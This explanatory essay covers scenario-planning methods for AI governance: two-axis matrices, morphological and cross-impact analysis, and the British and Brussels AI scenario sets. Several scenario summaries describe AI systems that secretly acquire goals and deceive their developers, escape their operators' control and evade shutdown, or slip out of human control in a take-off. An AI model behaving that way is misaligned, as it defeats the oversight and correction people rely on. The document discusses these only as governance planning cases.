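# Expert-Built Scenarios and Actor Maps for Long-Range AI Governance

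## Scenarios, determining factors and actor maps

Scenario planning is a method of preparing for a future that nobody can forecast with confidence. A scenario is an internally coherent account of one way the future could go. Planners write several plausible but quite different scenarios, then work out how a decision they face today would turn out in each. The method developed in military research and the oil industry, and governments now apply it to subjects such as ageing and carbon emissions. People working on AI governance (the laws, institutions and agreements that steer the development and use of AI) have also used it since about 2017.

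Scenarios start from determining factors, which are features of the world whose outcome would change the future in question. Examples include how fast AI systems improve and how far states cooperate over AI. Many sources call these factors drivers, parameters or dimensions.

Planners also need to know whose actions shape these factors. An actor map records the actors in a field, the power each has over the others and the goals each pursues. Power here means the ability to change what other actors do or can do. A government that can block exports of computer chips has power over a frontier developer (a company or state project that trains the most capable AI systems). The developer may also have some power over the government if ministries depend on its models. To judge a particular proposal, planners add each actor's position on it, from strong opposition to strong support, and its salience,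 meaning how much the actor cares about the issue compared with its other concerns. A company may strongly oppose a reporting rule but do nothing about it because a lawsuit matters more to the company.

### Why several futures and not one forecast

Forecasting AI sometimes works very well. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner et al., 2020) describes how Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their 1995 textbook, plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would pass Garry Kasparov's level in 1997. But they were forecasting a single number with thirty years of records, and the rules of chess had stayed the same. Forecasts on broader questions have been worse. *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, 2019) cites a 2005 collection in which AI researchers wrote about the next 25 years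 of their field and mentioned neural networks, which soon came to dominate it, only once in passing.

*The Futures Toolkit* (2024), from the UK's Government Office for Science, explains that most forecasting models project past trends forward using a fixed view of how the whole system operates. Users can vary the assumptions to get high, medium and low results, but all three come from the same model, and the system itself may change over longer periods. The toolkit instead depicts the future as a cone that widens with distance from the present, with the continuation of current trends as one line through the middle.

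AI policy also faces deep uncertainty, meaning that experts cannot agree on the probabilities of different outcomes or on the model that would produce them. In surveys that Brundage cites, some AI researchers were close to certain that the technology's effects would be very bad, and others were certain they would be very good. Averaging such answers gives a number that describes almost nobody's view. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which describes five futures for British policymakers, therefore does not estimate how likely each one is, and expects the real future to contain elements of all five. But a department that can prepare for only two of the five must still choose which two, partly by judging how likely each one is.

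A scenario also differs from a description of the future its writers want. Planners sometimes describe such a future ("visioning") and reason backwards to the steps that would lead there ("backcasting"), but those are separate exercises with a different purpose. When scenario writers let their preferences shape the set, they tend to produce one good future and several warnings. The toolkit cautions against giving pleasant names to the futures one likes.

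Scenarios are meant to help people prepare, not to forecast the future or describe the one they want. *Exploring artificial intelligence futures*, a survey of the available tools, finds none that reliably predicts the future of AI, but several that widen the range of futures people consider and give them a common language for debating them.

### The usual procedure

Planners begin with a question and a date. The question determines what the study covers, so a study of the future of the car will miss changes that a study of mobility would catch. The toolkit recommends a date at least five years ahead, and generally ten to twenty. AI has shortened this horizon. *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, looks only four years ahead, with brief notes on 2040.

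The next step is to list the determining factors. Workshop groups often consider political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental causes in turn, so that a group of engineers, for example, does not list only engineering problems. Each factor should state a direction of change, such as "sustained economic growth in China" rather than "the economy". The factors, and later their ratings, usually come from expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting judgements from people with relevant knowledge. This can involve interviews, a workshop or a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the group's, which are usually anonymous.

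The group then plots every factor on a chart with impact on one axis and uncertainty on the other. Impact is how much the future would differ depending on how the factor turns out (the toolkit instead uses "importance", meaning importance to the policy area). Factors that score high on both are critical uncertainties and go into the scenarios. If a factor has high impact but its outcome looks settled, planners act on it now and treat that outcome as true in every scenario. They either watch or drop factors with little impact.

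This sorting deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. If the group wrongly marks an open question as settled, every scenario contains the same mistake, and comparing the scenarios won't reveal it. A panel in 2005 that assumed neural networks would keep their minor role could have written four very different scenarios and been wrong in all of them.

Once planners have identified the critical uncertainties, they describe two or more possible states for each, combine the states, and keep a few combinations that are coherent and very different from one another. For each combination, they work out which actors are strong, which have lost influence, and how governments, companies and citizens would behave. Then they write the narratives, often with invented headlines or a day in someone's life.

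The last step is the stress test, in which planners check how a policy would fare in each scenario and what would make it fail. A policy that does well in all of them can go ahead, and one that fails in all of them needs revision. If it works in only some, planners can modify it or keep it as a contingency plan. *AI Scenarios 2030* leaves out any intervention by the UK government because a scenario that already included the government's response could not be used to test it.

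### Two uncertainties, four futures

The simplest form of the method uses two critical uncertainties. Planners draw each as an axis between opposite outcomes and cross the axes to make four quadrants, with a scenario in each. The toolkit's example comes from a project on how British society might change by 2050. One axis ran from low to high economic growth and technical progress, and the other from low to high social cohesion and trust in institutions. The four scenarios were Slow Lane Society, Self-Preservation Society, Metropolitan Society and Atomised Society.

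The two-axis method is appealing because eight to twelve people can do it in four or five hours and the result is easy to remember. The axes should be independent, because if high growth nearly always brought high trust, two of the quadrants would describe worlds that hardly ever occur.

The toolkit suggests starting with at least ten critical uncertainties, but the matrix has only two axes, so a group must discard most of the uncertainties or combine several into one axis. The British project's cohesion axis combined trust in government, whether businesses accept strict emissions targets and whether people share housing. Its matrix therefore has no quadrant for a future in which trust in government recovers while businesses fight the targets.

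The number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable as planners add axes. With two states per factor, *n* factors give 2ⁿ combinations, so two factors give four, while the six critical uncertainties in *AI Scenarios 2030* give 64. Planners who want to keep more than two factors turn to morphological analysis, which lists all the combinations and removes the inconsistent ones. The matrix also leaves out time, so it cannot show a world moving from one quadrant to another, and it does not include actors unless planners add them.

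### RAND, Shell and the French school

*Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019), on human-level AI, traces scenario planning to the RAND Corporation in the 1960s. The Delphi method also originated at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US military, where staff had worked on it since the 1950s. The corporate version of scenario planning came from Royal Dutch Shell, where the planner Pierre Wack used scenarios in the early 1970s. His admirers credit them with Shell's calm response to the oil crisis of that decade, because its managers had already thought through such a shock. Much of the method's reputation rests on this story, which covers one company in one crisis and is told mostly by people who practise scenario planning.

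Shell's planners then spread the practice. According to strategy+business, Peter Schwartz and Napier Collyns left to co-found a consultancy, the Global Business Network. Their two-by-two matrix became what most clients understood by "scenario". *The Current state of scenario development (2007)* presents this success as somewhat regrettable, because the matrix is only one of more than two dozen techniques and many practitioners had never heard of the others. *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning* (Bradfield, Wright and colleagues, 2005) sorts the techniques into three main schools and quotes another writer's description of the whole field as "methodological chaos".

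One of the alternatives developed in France around Michel Godet, whose first work in the mid-1970s included a study of nuclear energy. *Structural Analysis with the MICMAC Method & Actors' Strategy with MACTOR Method*, by Arcade, Godet and colleagues, divides the process into three stages. Analysts first find the variables that matter most in the system. They then study the actors' strategies, using matrices of actors and objectives that Godet developed, to find the issues that could produce alliances or conflicts. They build scenarios last, from plausible answers to the questions that the first two stages raised.

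In the two-by-two method, a group decides what the world is like and then asks how the actors would behave in it. Godet's method analyses the actors first, so their conflicts help decide which worlds are worth describing. This order suits AI governance, where a few companies and governments make many of the choices that others experience as trends. The French school also differs from the British toolkit in how it treats probability. Its analysts ask experts how likely each hypothesis is, both on its own and given the others, then calculate a probability for each scenario and select from the most probable. Anyone who takes deep uncertainty seriously will doubt these numbers, but they do let others see and dispute the experts' assumptions.

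### Brundage's three trials

Miles Brundage's doctoral dissertation at Arizona State University was an early attempt to bring these methods to AI governance. He complained that writers on the future of AI kept starting from scratch. Energy policy had official statistics, decades of shared scenarios and, in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a rigorous process for collecting expert views, but AI had no equivalent. Brundage tried expert elicitation, scenario planning and formal modelling.

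The main elicitation was a February 2017 workshop on malicious uses of AI, which he chaired with Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. About three dozen specialists took part, from fields ranging from machine learning to counterterrorism. On the second day they rated possible countermeasures for usefulness and tractability. They were nearly unanimous on some and deeply divided on others. They predicted the general developments well but were less consistent on the details. For example, they expected AI to produce fake media but did not consider face-swapped "revenge porn" videos, which soon appeared online.

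The scenario workshop followed in Oxford in June 2017, with 11 participants. They looked for factors that were uncertain, important and open to influence, and settled on two. One was whether AI development would be competitive or cooperative. The other was whether it would be "securitised", meaning that governments treat AI as a security matter, classify research and restrict exports. Earlier discussions had tended to conflate the two. Small groups then sketched a world for each of the four combinations.

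| | Cooperative | Competitive |
|---|---|---|
| Securitised | "Collective Security" or "AI Arms Control": large technology companies, big governments, diplomats and international bodies matter; universities matter less | No name: China, the US and its allies compete; nationalisation, export controls, strong surveillance |
| Not securitised | "Moderate AI Progress for the Public Good" or "Nice Happy-Clappy World": companies compete over products but share research | "The Market for AI": investors remain important, and whatever yields data gets automated |

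The scenarios' names alone show which world their creators preferred. The choice of axes is a harder problem, because some axes are factors that people can influence, such as cooperation between states. Such a factor is a good subject for research but an awkward condition to test governance proposals against, because a proposal might itself try to bring it about.

The workshop showed little as an experiment. Brundage had expected participants to leave less sure of their predictions, but their average confidence barely changed, from 58.75 to 58.59 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the group was too small to show an effect anyway. Participants debated the axes for so long that nobody turned the sketches into full narratives. Brundage also searched two influential policy documents, the White House's 2016 report on AI and a 2017 primer by Ryan Calo, for the concerns the group had raised. Neither contained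 the word "terrorist" or much on the multilateral schemes the group had discussed. Finding such gaps does not show that a plan would fail.

The most useful result was that the dominant actors varied by quadrant, with intelligence agencies dominating some and companies or academics others. Brundage concluded that what actors do today can change how much power they and others have later. For example, researchers who persuade governments that AI is a security matter may lose influence over AI as a result. His survey results were consistent with this. Two of nine respondents thought the US government was "very involved" in AI at the time, and five expected it to be in future.

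Brundage began building a simulation of what happens when developers share their results, and used game theory to examine what people meant by an "AI arms race". In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so stopping the race requires changing the rewards. In a Stag Hunt, each side prefers to cooperate if it trusts the other to do the same, so assurances may be enough. An actor map that gets the actors' goals wrong will therefore lead its users to the wrong remedy.

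### The 2019 workshop in Puerto Rico

In January 2019 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks, held a workshop and conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. *Beneficial AGI 2019* (Gronlund, 2019) gives the programme. The strategy session on 4 January opened with a talk by Avin on AGI scenarios and a panel on which "scenario ingredients" were most likely. Groups then had an hour to work on scenarios.

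Cussins's *Strategy Workshop Summary* describes a workshop where participants advised "Bob", the imaginary leader of a company that wants to build AGI, on development, deployment and the surrounding landscape. Participants also played roles, and those in seemingly powerful positions complained that they had too few tools. Poor coordination, sometimes within a single group, made it harder to act decisively, while channels for monitoring and communication made it easier for players to act. These are impressions from one event, but they suggest that an actor map based on job titles may overstate some actors' power. The participants proposed ten action items, including anonymous markets for whistleblowing and a system of private regulators, but the programme set aside no time to try each proposal in each scenario.

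A panel at the workshop discussed who the relevant actors are and how stable that configuration is. It has since changed. The Government Office for Science dates the end of America's uncontested lead in AI to January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a system that had cost far less to train than its Western rivals. DeepSeek did not exist in 2019, so a map from the Puerto Rico workshop would have lacked a major actor within six years, well within the toolkit's normal horizon of ten to twenty years.

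## How governments and think tanks build AI scenarios with experts

Morphological analysis lets planners consider more factors than fit on a two-axis matrix. They form every combination of the factors' possible states and remove the inconsistent ones. The UK's Government Office for Science and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, have both built AI scenarios this way.

The method is practical because planners check pairs of states instead of whole futures. When two states cannot coexist, planners can discard every combination that contains both. Nine factors with four states each produce 262,144 combinations, but planners have to judge only 576 pairs (Ritchey, 2015, *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*).

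Ritchey separates three grounds for ruling out a pair:

- **Logic.** Swedish planners considered building bomb shelters only in the largest cities, and also considered giving everyone in Sweden the same quality of shelter. They could not do both.
- **Evidence.** Nobody can yet prevent an earthquake, so a disaster plan cannot pair earthquakes with prevention.
- **Norms.** Swedish fire chiefs said that a rescue service could own specialised equipment without having trained its crews to use it, but that buying it would be bad policy.

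He wants groups to write down the reason for each exclusion as they make it, because they soon forget. In a later overview, *General Morphological Analysis*, Ritchey (2022) adds that groups should use normative exclusions with care and label them clearly. A typical exercise removes 90% or even 99% of the combinations. Models of the distant future often keep far more, because people can confidently rule out so little.

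### The British scenarios of 2023

Officials rushed to prepare the British government's first set of scenarios for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. The Government Office for Science published the set in April 2025 as *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). Over 70 experts from universities, companies and government departments contributed through workshops and peer review.

The team started with 27 narrower uncertainties and grouped them into five critical ones: how capable AI systems are, who owns and can access them, how safe they are, how widely people use them, and the geopolitical context. For each, it described two extreme outcomes for 2030. At the low end of capability, AI improves gradually and only responds to requests under human oversight. At the high end, it acts without human input, improves itself and sets its own goals. The Government Office for Science admitted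 that these outcomes were "unrealistically binary", but having only two for each uncertainty kept the number of combinations down to 32.

The team then tested each outcome against every other and discarded the combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent. Thirteen remained, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting. The methodology chapter does not list the 19 rejected combinations or the reasons for rejecting them, so readers cannot tell whether the team rejected a combination because it was contradictory or because it seemed unlikely in 2023.

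Clustering left gaps here, as it does in a two-axis matrix. The geopolitical axis combined cooperation on AI with the general level of conflict and the state of supply chains, so it had no obvious place for an AI treaty between hostile powers, even though hostile powers most need arms control.

The team replaced the binary outcomes with scores from 1 to 5 for the final narratives. No scenario scored above 3 for global cooperation. The office left out largely favourable futures because it wanted to keep government action out of the scenarios, and most of its experts thought good outcomes would require such action. As a result, a department could not use the scenarios to see how its policy would work in a cooperative world.

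### The 2026 update

AI had changed so much by 2026 that the office rewrote the scenarios with the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It kept the old uncertainties with small adjustments, mainly separating labour displacement from adoption, because how widely people use AI is a different question from how it affects jobs. This made six uncertainties, each on a five-point scale.

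The scores below come from the scenario narratives.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

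In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028, the AI market suffers a correction, and most harms stay contained. Progress is just as slow in Open Frontier, but open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, nearly catch up with proprietary ones. Many countries compete, prices fall, and attackers generally outpace defenders.

The next two scenarios assume that AI can do most of the tasks a remote worker could. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most decisions, unemployment remains stable and allies agree on safety standards. In Transformation Economy, two American companies supply most users, firms replace workers quickly, and much of the profit leaves Britain. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An American public-private partnership controls the leading systems, which have secretly acquired goals of their own. China is close behind, and neither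 side wants to slow down.

A score of 1 means the lowest plausible outcome for 2030, so AI is considerably better than in 2026 even in Slow Burn. The scores are rough. For example, Slow Burn gets a 2 for access in the office's annex but a 3 in the narrative.

Six uncertainties, each rated on a five-point scale, allow 15,625 combinations. The office says it used the same method as in 2023, but it reports no new elimination or vote, and four of the five scenarios are reworked versions of old ones. The scales seem to have helped the team describe and adjust its scenarios more than discover new ones. Reworking old scenarios is a reasonable way to update a set that departments already use, but it means the choices made in 2023 still shape the set.

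The new scenario, Augmented Growth, gives the set a cooperative future and a better balance of risks and opportunities. To make room for it, the team merged two old scenarios, Unpredictable Advanced AI and Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, into Take-Off. The merger removed two useful combinations.

The new set no longer includes a scenario in which AI is very capable but few people use it. Unpredictable Advanced AI had scored 5 for capability and 2 for use, but in the new set adoption is at least 4 wherever capability is 3 or more. The office acknowledges that high capability could coexist with low adoption if laws, costs or public attitudes limit use. The new set also lacks a scenario that combines rapid progress with fairly safe systems, as Knife's Edge did with scores of 5 for capability and 4 for safety. Take-Off, now the only rapid-progress scenario, is also the one in which AI deceives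 its developers. If a policy fails in Take-Off, policymakers will have to work out whether the speed or the deception caused the failure.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) argues that the five British scenarios explore possible worlds without focusing on what a government must be able to do in them. It also finds, in a first assessment, that every scenario in its own library of AI crises fits at least two of the five worlds. An emergency planner who knows which world has arrived therefore still knows little about which crises to expect. However, the office designed the British scenarios to be broad and tells departments to write their own more specific versions.

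### Nine yes-or-no questions

The Centre for Future Generations worked on its scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025 and published them in July 2025. Its staff first collected 25 factors (the published list has 22) that could change major decisions about AI policy, investment or research. They then looked for factors that were as causally independent of one another as possible. This excluded "upstream" factors such as a global economic crisis, which matter mainly through what they cause, and "downstream" factors, which mostly follow from the others.

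Nine factors remained, and the Centre for Future Generations turned each into a yes-or-no question.

| Factor | What counts as "yes" |
|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI reliably plans and performs well-defined tasks of more than five steps that are common in low-to-average paying jobs |
| Automated AI research | AI can speed up the whole of AI research and development at least threefold |
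| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards prevent large-scale misuse, such as an attack that kills more than a million people |
| Scalable alignment | Developers know how to make AI share their goals even when people can no longer judge its work |
| Narrow US lead | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
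| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download a model whose training took more than 10²⁷ calculations |
| Escalating US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched very large projects to win a decisive advantage through AI |
| Multilateral safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, bind themselves to restrict the most powerful or risky AI |

The thresholds make the scenarios more precise than terms like "advanced AI" or "strong competition" would, and people can later check most of them. But the cutoffs are sharp, so a lead of eleven months counts as narrow and one of thirteen months does not. The answers also record only whether something happens, without giving a date.

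The choice of factors is debatable too. The Centre dropped job losses as a factor because it considered them largely a result of how autonomous AI becomes. The British team gave labour displacement its own axis, which helps distinguish scenarios such as Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, which have the same capability score but very different outcomes for workers.

### What the Centre ruled out

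Nine yes-or-no factors give 2⁹, or 512, combinations. The Centre's staff reviewed pairs and triplets of answers and discarded those they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. For example, they ruled out an escalating US–China rivalry without automated AI research. A quarter of all combinations contain that pair of answers, so ruling it out removes 128 and leaves 384.

The Centre published four exclusions. They overlap, so the last column counts what remains after applying each one together with those above it.

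| Excluded | Main ground | Removes alone | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear front-runner and narrow US lead, with no multilateral agreement | Logic, with an added assumption | 64 | 448 |
| Escalating rivalry without automated AI research | Contested judgement | 128 | 336 |
| No scalable alignment and no automated AI research | Relevance | 128 | 280 |
| Powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse | Relevance | 128 | 210 |

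The front-runner rule comes closest to logic. If an American company is a year ahead of everyone, it is a year ahead of China, so the US lead cannot be narrow. But the front-runner could be Chinese. The leading American developer would then be behind, and so certainly less than a year ahead, and both answers could be "yes". The rule therefore depends on an assumption that China will not take a clear lead. (The Centre's explanation of this rule also describes a narrow lead as one of at least a year, the opposite of its own definition.)

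The rivalry rule rests on the Centre's judgement that AI would probably not become a top national security priority unless it was accelerating its own development. But governments often act on what they fear a rival will achieve, and they could spend heavily on a race to automate research that neither side wins. The rule excludes that future, which a policymaker might well want to prepare for. The British team included a similar future in its Open Frontier scenario, where AI progress slows while the world divides into American and Chinese spheres and cyberwarfare between states escalates.

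The Centre based the other two exclusions on what would be useful to policymakers. It considered alignment less critical if AI never automates research. The staff probably meant to treat the solved and unsolved versions of these slower futures as one, although the rule as written keeps only those in which somebody has solved alignment. Even on the likelier reading, the exclusion is disputable, because in Open Frontier, AI systems escape their operators' control and evade shutdown despite slow progress.

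The Centre says it left out futures where powerful open-weight models cause no large-scale misuse because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because such futures are unlikely. However, the answers it prints beside this explanation describe open models with failed guardrails, which is the case it meant to keep. This mismatch does not change the number of exclusions.

A true contradiction rules out a future permanently, but a judgement about governments should be reviewed when governments do something surprising. A future that the staff set aside as less relevant could still happen. Someone who reads only the finished scenarios and finds no harmless open models among them could easily conclude that experts thought such models impossible.

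### From 210 combinations to five scenarios

The four rules leave 210 of the 512 combinations, or 41%. The British team kept 13 of 32, also 41%. Both figures are far above the 1 to 10% that Ritchey considers normal, as one would expect with questions about the future of a whole technology. Consistency checks therefore ruled out only some of the combinations, and the experts and authors chose among the rest based on what they found interesting or useful.

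Staff at the Centre grouped the remaining combinations into about ten narratives, roughly the number they had expected, since they did not want to overwhelm readers. They gave a variation its own narrative only if changing that one factor would alter what the story meant for decision-makers. The Centre acknowledges that some nuances were lost.

The Centre then consulted outside experts through a process loosely based on the Delphi method. Twenty people commented on drafts in writing and in online discussions, mostly between September and November 2024, and some added comments until April 2025. In the first draft, the arms race scenario led to open conflict, but some experts thought a long standoff was just as relevant, so the final version includes both endings. The rise of Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek's led the staff to add an ending in which many developers around the world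 take part in rapid progress. They made that change too late for structured outside review.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents the result as five scenarios with two endings each:

- **Plateau.** AI hits technical limits. Either cheap, modest systems spread widely and people adapt, or a research collective breaks the safeguards on a powerful open model and hackers use the uncensored versions to cause chaos.
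- **Big AI.** A few American companies dominate. They supply tireless digital workers, or become so powerful that governments cannot challenge them.
- **Diplomacy.** A major incident slows development. Progress continues under tight control, or countries agree a pause that competition then undermines.
- **Arms Race.** The US and China compete through state-backed projects, which end in a war over Taiwan or in lasting division.
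- **Take-off.** AI rapidly improves itself. People lose control of it, or the technology spreads among many developers.

The Centre simplifies all this for readers into two axes, fast or gradual progress and centralised or decentralised development. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) admit in *Advanced AI* that neither axis is precisely defined and that each scenario's position is approximate. After eight months of work on nine factors, the resulting picture is much like the familiar two-by-two matrix. The extra factors still matter in the narratives, but most readers will probably remember the picture. Like the British office, the Centre declined to say how likely each future is.

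### Cross-impact balance analysis

Cross-impact balance analysis is a stricter filter than a pairwise check, which tests only whether two states can coexist. It also accounts for which state causes the other and how several weak influences might add up. The Stuttgart researcher Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed it in 2001 from a family of methods dating to the 1960s.

Experts score how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of another, usually from −3 to +3. For any combination, analysts add up the scores that bear on each factor. The combination survives only if every factor is already in the state with the highest total, or ties for it. Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, writes the condition as

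Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l), for every factor *j* and every state *l* it could take.

Here *zᵢ* is the state of factor *i* in the combination, and *C* holds the experts' scores for how one state influences another.

Suppose a panel scores how two of the Centre's factors, automated AI research and rivalry, affect each other. The panel thinks that automated research strongly promotes an escalating rivalry (+2) and hinders a contained one (−2). Without automated research, escalation gets −1 and containment +1. The panel also thinks that an escalating rivalry makes automated research more likely, because governments pay for it, so it gives automation +1 and no automation −1. A contained rivalry has no effect on automation.

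| Automated research | Rivalry | Pressure on rivalry | Pressure on research | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Escalating | To stay (+2 against −2) | To stay (+1 against −1) | Survives |
| Yes | Contained | To escalate (+2 against −2) | None | Fails |
| No | Escalating | To become contained (+1 against −1) | To automate (+1 against −1) | Fails |
| No | Contained | To stay (+1 against −1) | None | Survives |

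The Centre's rule excluded only escalation without automated research. With these scores, cross-impact balance analysis also excludes a world with automated research and a contained rivalry, which is the kind of world many governance proposals are meant to bring about.

Suppose the panel adds a third factor, a multilateral agreement that promotes containment by 3 and hinders escalation by 3. The totals are now +1 for containment and −1 for escalation, so the peaceful world is possible again, as long as the other factors don't rule out the agreement itself. If the experts judge the agreement to be weaker and score its influence at 1 instead of 3, the totals reverse and the peaceful world is ruled out.

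The filter rejects a larger share of combinations when there are more factors. Weimer-Jehle gives the example of five people who influence one another's opinions and can each approve, disapprove or be indifferent. Only two of the 243 combinations pass the filter. Everyone is indifferent in the first, and two people approve and three disapprove in the second. These combinations also reveal indirect effects, since two of the five people have the same opinion in both although neither directly influences the other.

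Analysts can also start from an inconsistent combination, move each factor to its most favoured state and repeat. In Weimer-Jehle's example, five such steps lead to a stable combination, though other systems can keep cycling through the same combinations. The steps have no dates, so they suggest the direction of change but not its speed.

Researchers have used the method mostly on energy and climate. *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios* applies it to a widely used set of emissions scenarios from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. It argues that weak consistency checks may have artificially narrowed the range of futures that climate researchers consider. Stricter checks can widen that range because they examine every combination and may find coherent ones that nobody had imagined.

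Neither AI project reports using cross-impact balance analysis, and the workload may be one reason. The Centre's nine factors would need 288 scores, and six factors on five-point scales would need 750. *Cross-Impact Analysis with Crowdsourcing for Constructing Consistent Scenarios* lists common complaints about cross-impact methods, including the time they take, their dependence on a small pool of experts and inconsistent scoring. The British team's 2026 annex already describes in words how a high or low outcome on each uncertainty tends to affect the others, and experts could turn those descriptions into scores.

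The annex also shows why that would be hard. It says that global safety standards would require high cooperation, but that poor security could drive countries to cooperate. Augmented Growth depends on dangerous incidents frightening governments into cooperating, after which security improves. A single table of scores cannot easily represent an influence that reverses partway through.

A more basic difficulty is that the method, as the Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes it, identifies possible stable futures, while an AI race between two governments may be unstable and still last longer than the four years that the British scenarios cover. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) also cautions that a combination can pass the test without making a fully coherent story. The method seems most useful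 for checking existing scenarios. If a scenario fails, its writers should be able to name the force that holds it together or explain why the period of instability matters.

### Which actors the scenarios include

The two projects also treated actors differently. The British scenarios leave out UK government action, which keeps them usable for testing policy but makes the futures they describe unlikely. The 2023 team itself called it implausible that the government would take no action before 2030.

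The rule that Britain cannot act also distorts the balance of power. In Take-Off, the US forms a partnership with its leading companies and China nationalises its AI sector, while Britain loses influence. Some of that weakness may be realistic, but some follows from the rule. Because the scenarios cannot show how Washington or a frontier developer would respond to a British move, the people running a test have to supply the response themselves.

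At least one scenario does not fully follow the rule. In Augmented Growth, allies including the Five Eyes countries have set shared safety standards. Britain belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so it has presumably helped write those standards. A team that wants to test a British proposal for international standards should first remove the existing ones from the scenario.

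In the Centre's scenarios, every government acts. In the version of Plateau that ends in chaos, the US, the EU and China ban the open release of the largest models, and the EU turns its cybersecurity agency into a police force with emergency powers. This shows readers how a crisis might change what governments are willing to do. But the scenario is hard to use for testing a ban on open models, because it already includes one that comes too late. The Centre also uses invented companies, such as FrontierAI and OmniAI. This avoids awkward predictions about real firms, but readers can't compare a company's behaviour in the story with its record.

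The projects also differed in their approach to industry. The British team consulted people from companies in 2023, and its outside advisers in 2026 included Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Francesca Rossi of IBM. People in industry know what is technically feasible and how their firms make decisions. They also have a stake in how officials imagine the future, such as whether a scenario makes dominance by a few companies look inevitable.

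The Centre invited experts from universities, civil society and government, and excluded anyone with a direct industry affiliation. This protected it from commercial influence but left it without current inside knowledge, though one expert, Daniel Kokotajlo, had older knowledge from working at OpenAI. The Centre also asked its panel whether the drafts represented the key actors well, a sensible and easy question that few scenario projects report asking. But the panel could judge the portrayal of frontier developers only from outside, and those companies make many of the decisions that determine how the scenarios unfold.

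Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and Hamish Hobbs advised both projects. The Centre also took the British government's use of morphological analysis as support for its choice of method. Both sets of scenarios include a slowdown, a world dominated by a few American companies and a runaway acceleration, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the projects had been independent.

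## Surveys of impact and uncertainty, and why the ratings are hard to test

The British and Brussels teams chose their factors largely through discussion and voting, so readers cannot see how important or how uncertain any one expert thought a factor was. A survey can record this by having many people answer the same questions separately, and researchers can then publish the numbers for others to reuse or dispute. But impact ratings in particular are almost impossible to check against events.

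### Rating 46 conditions one at a time

In *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) attempted an ambitious survey of this kind. All three worked at the National Intelligence University, a US government institution. They divided the future of AI into 14 dimensions. Six concern the technology, such as how capable it becomes and how widely it spreads. Three concern competition and risk, and five concern control, including who develops advanced AI first and how strong international governance is.

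Each dimension has three or four possible conditions. For the transition to advanced AI, they range from slow progress over decades to a fast takeoff, in which a system improves itself from roughly human level to far beyond it within days or even minutes. The paper's stated total is 47 conditions, but its table lists 46. The number of possible futures, 15,116,544, also fits 46, since it equals 4⁴ × 3¹⁰, with four conditions in four of the dimensions and three in the other ten.

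Because 15 million futures are too many to read through, Kilian and colleagues asked people to rate each condition separately on how likely it was and what overall impact it would have on society and security if it occurred. They approached universities, AI companies, and risk analysts in defence and intelligence, as well as online forums and conferences on AI risk. They received 79 surveys on likelihood but only 42 on impact. Many experts found impact hard to judge with confidence because it called for speculation and value judgements. The people who answered may have been unusually comfortable with such questions, and nobody knows how the others would have rated the same conditions.

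These are the average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, for three of the 14 dimensions.

| Dimension | Condition | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition | Slow | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| | Moderate, uncontrolled | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| | Moderate, competitive | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| | Fast takeoff | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Race dynamics | Cooperation | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| | Isolation | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| | Monopolisation by companies | 0.71 | 0.63 |
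| | Arms race | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| First developer | Coalition of states | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| | Single country | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| | Company, non-profit or university | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| | Individual | 0.56 | 0.31 |

Respondents gave fast takeoff the highest impact rating of any condition and an arms race the second highest, but they thought an arms race was much more likely. They also expected a private or academic institution to develop advanced AI first, though that category groups Google with university laboratories, which have far less money and influence.

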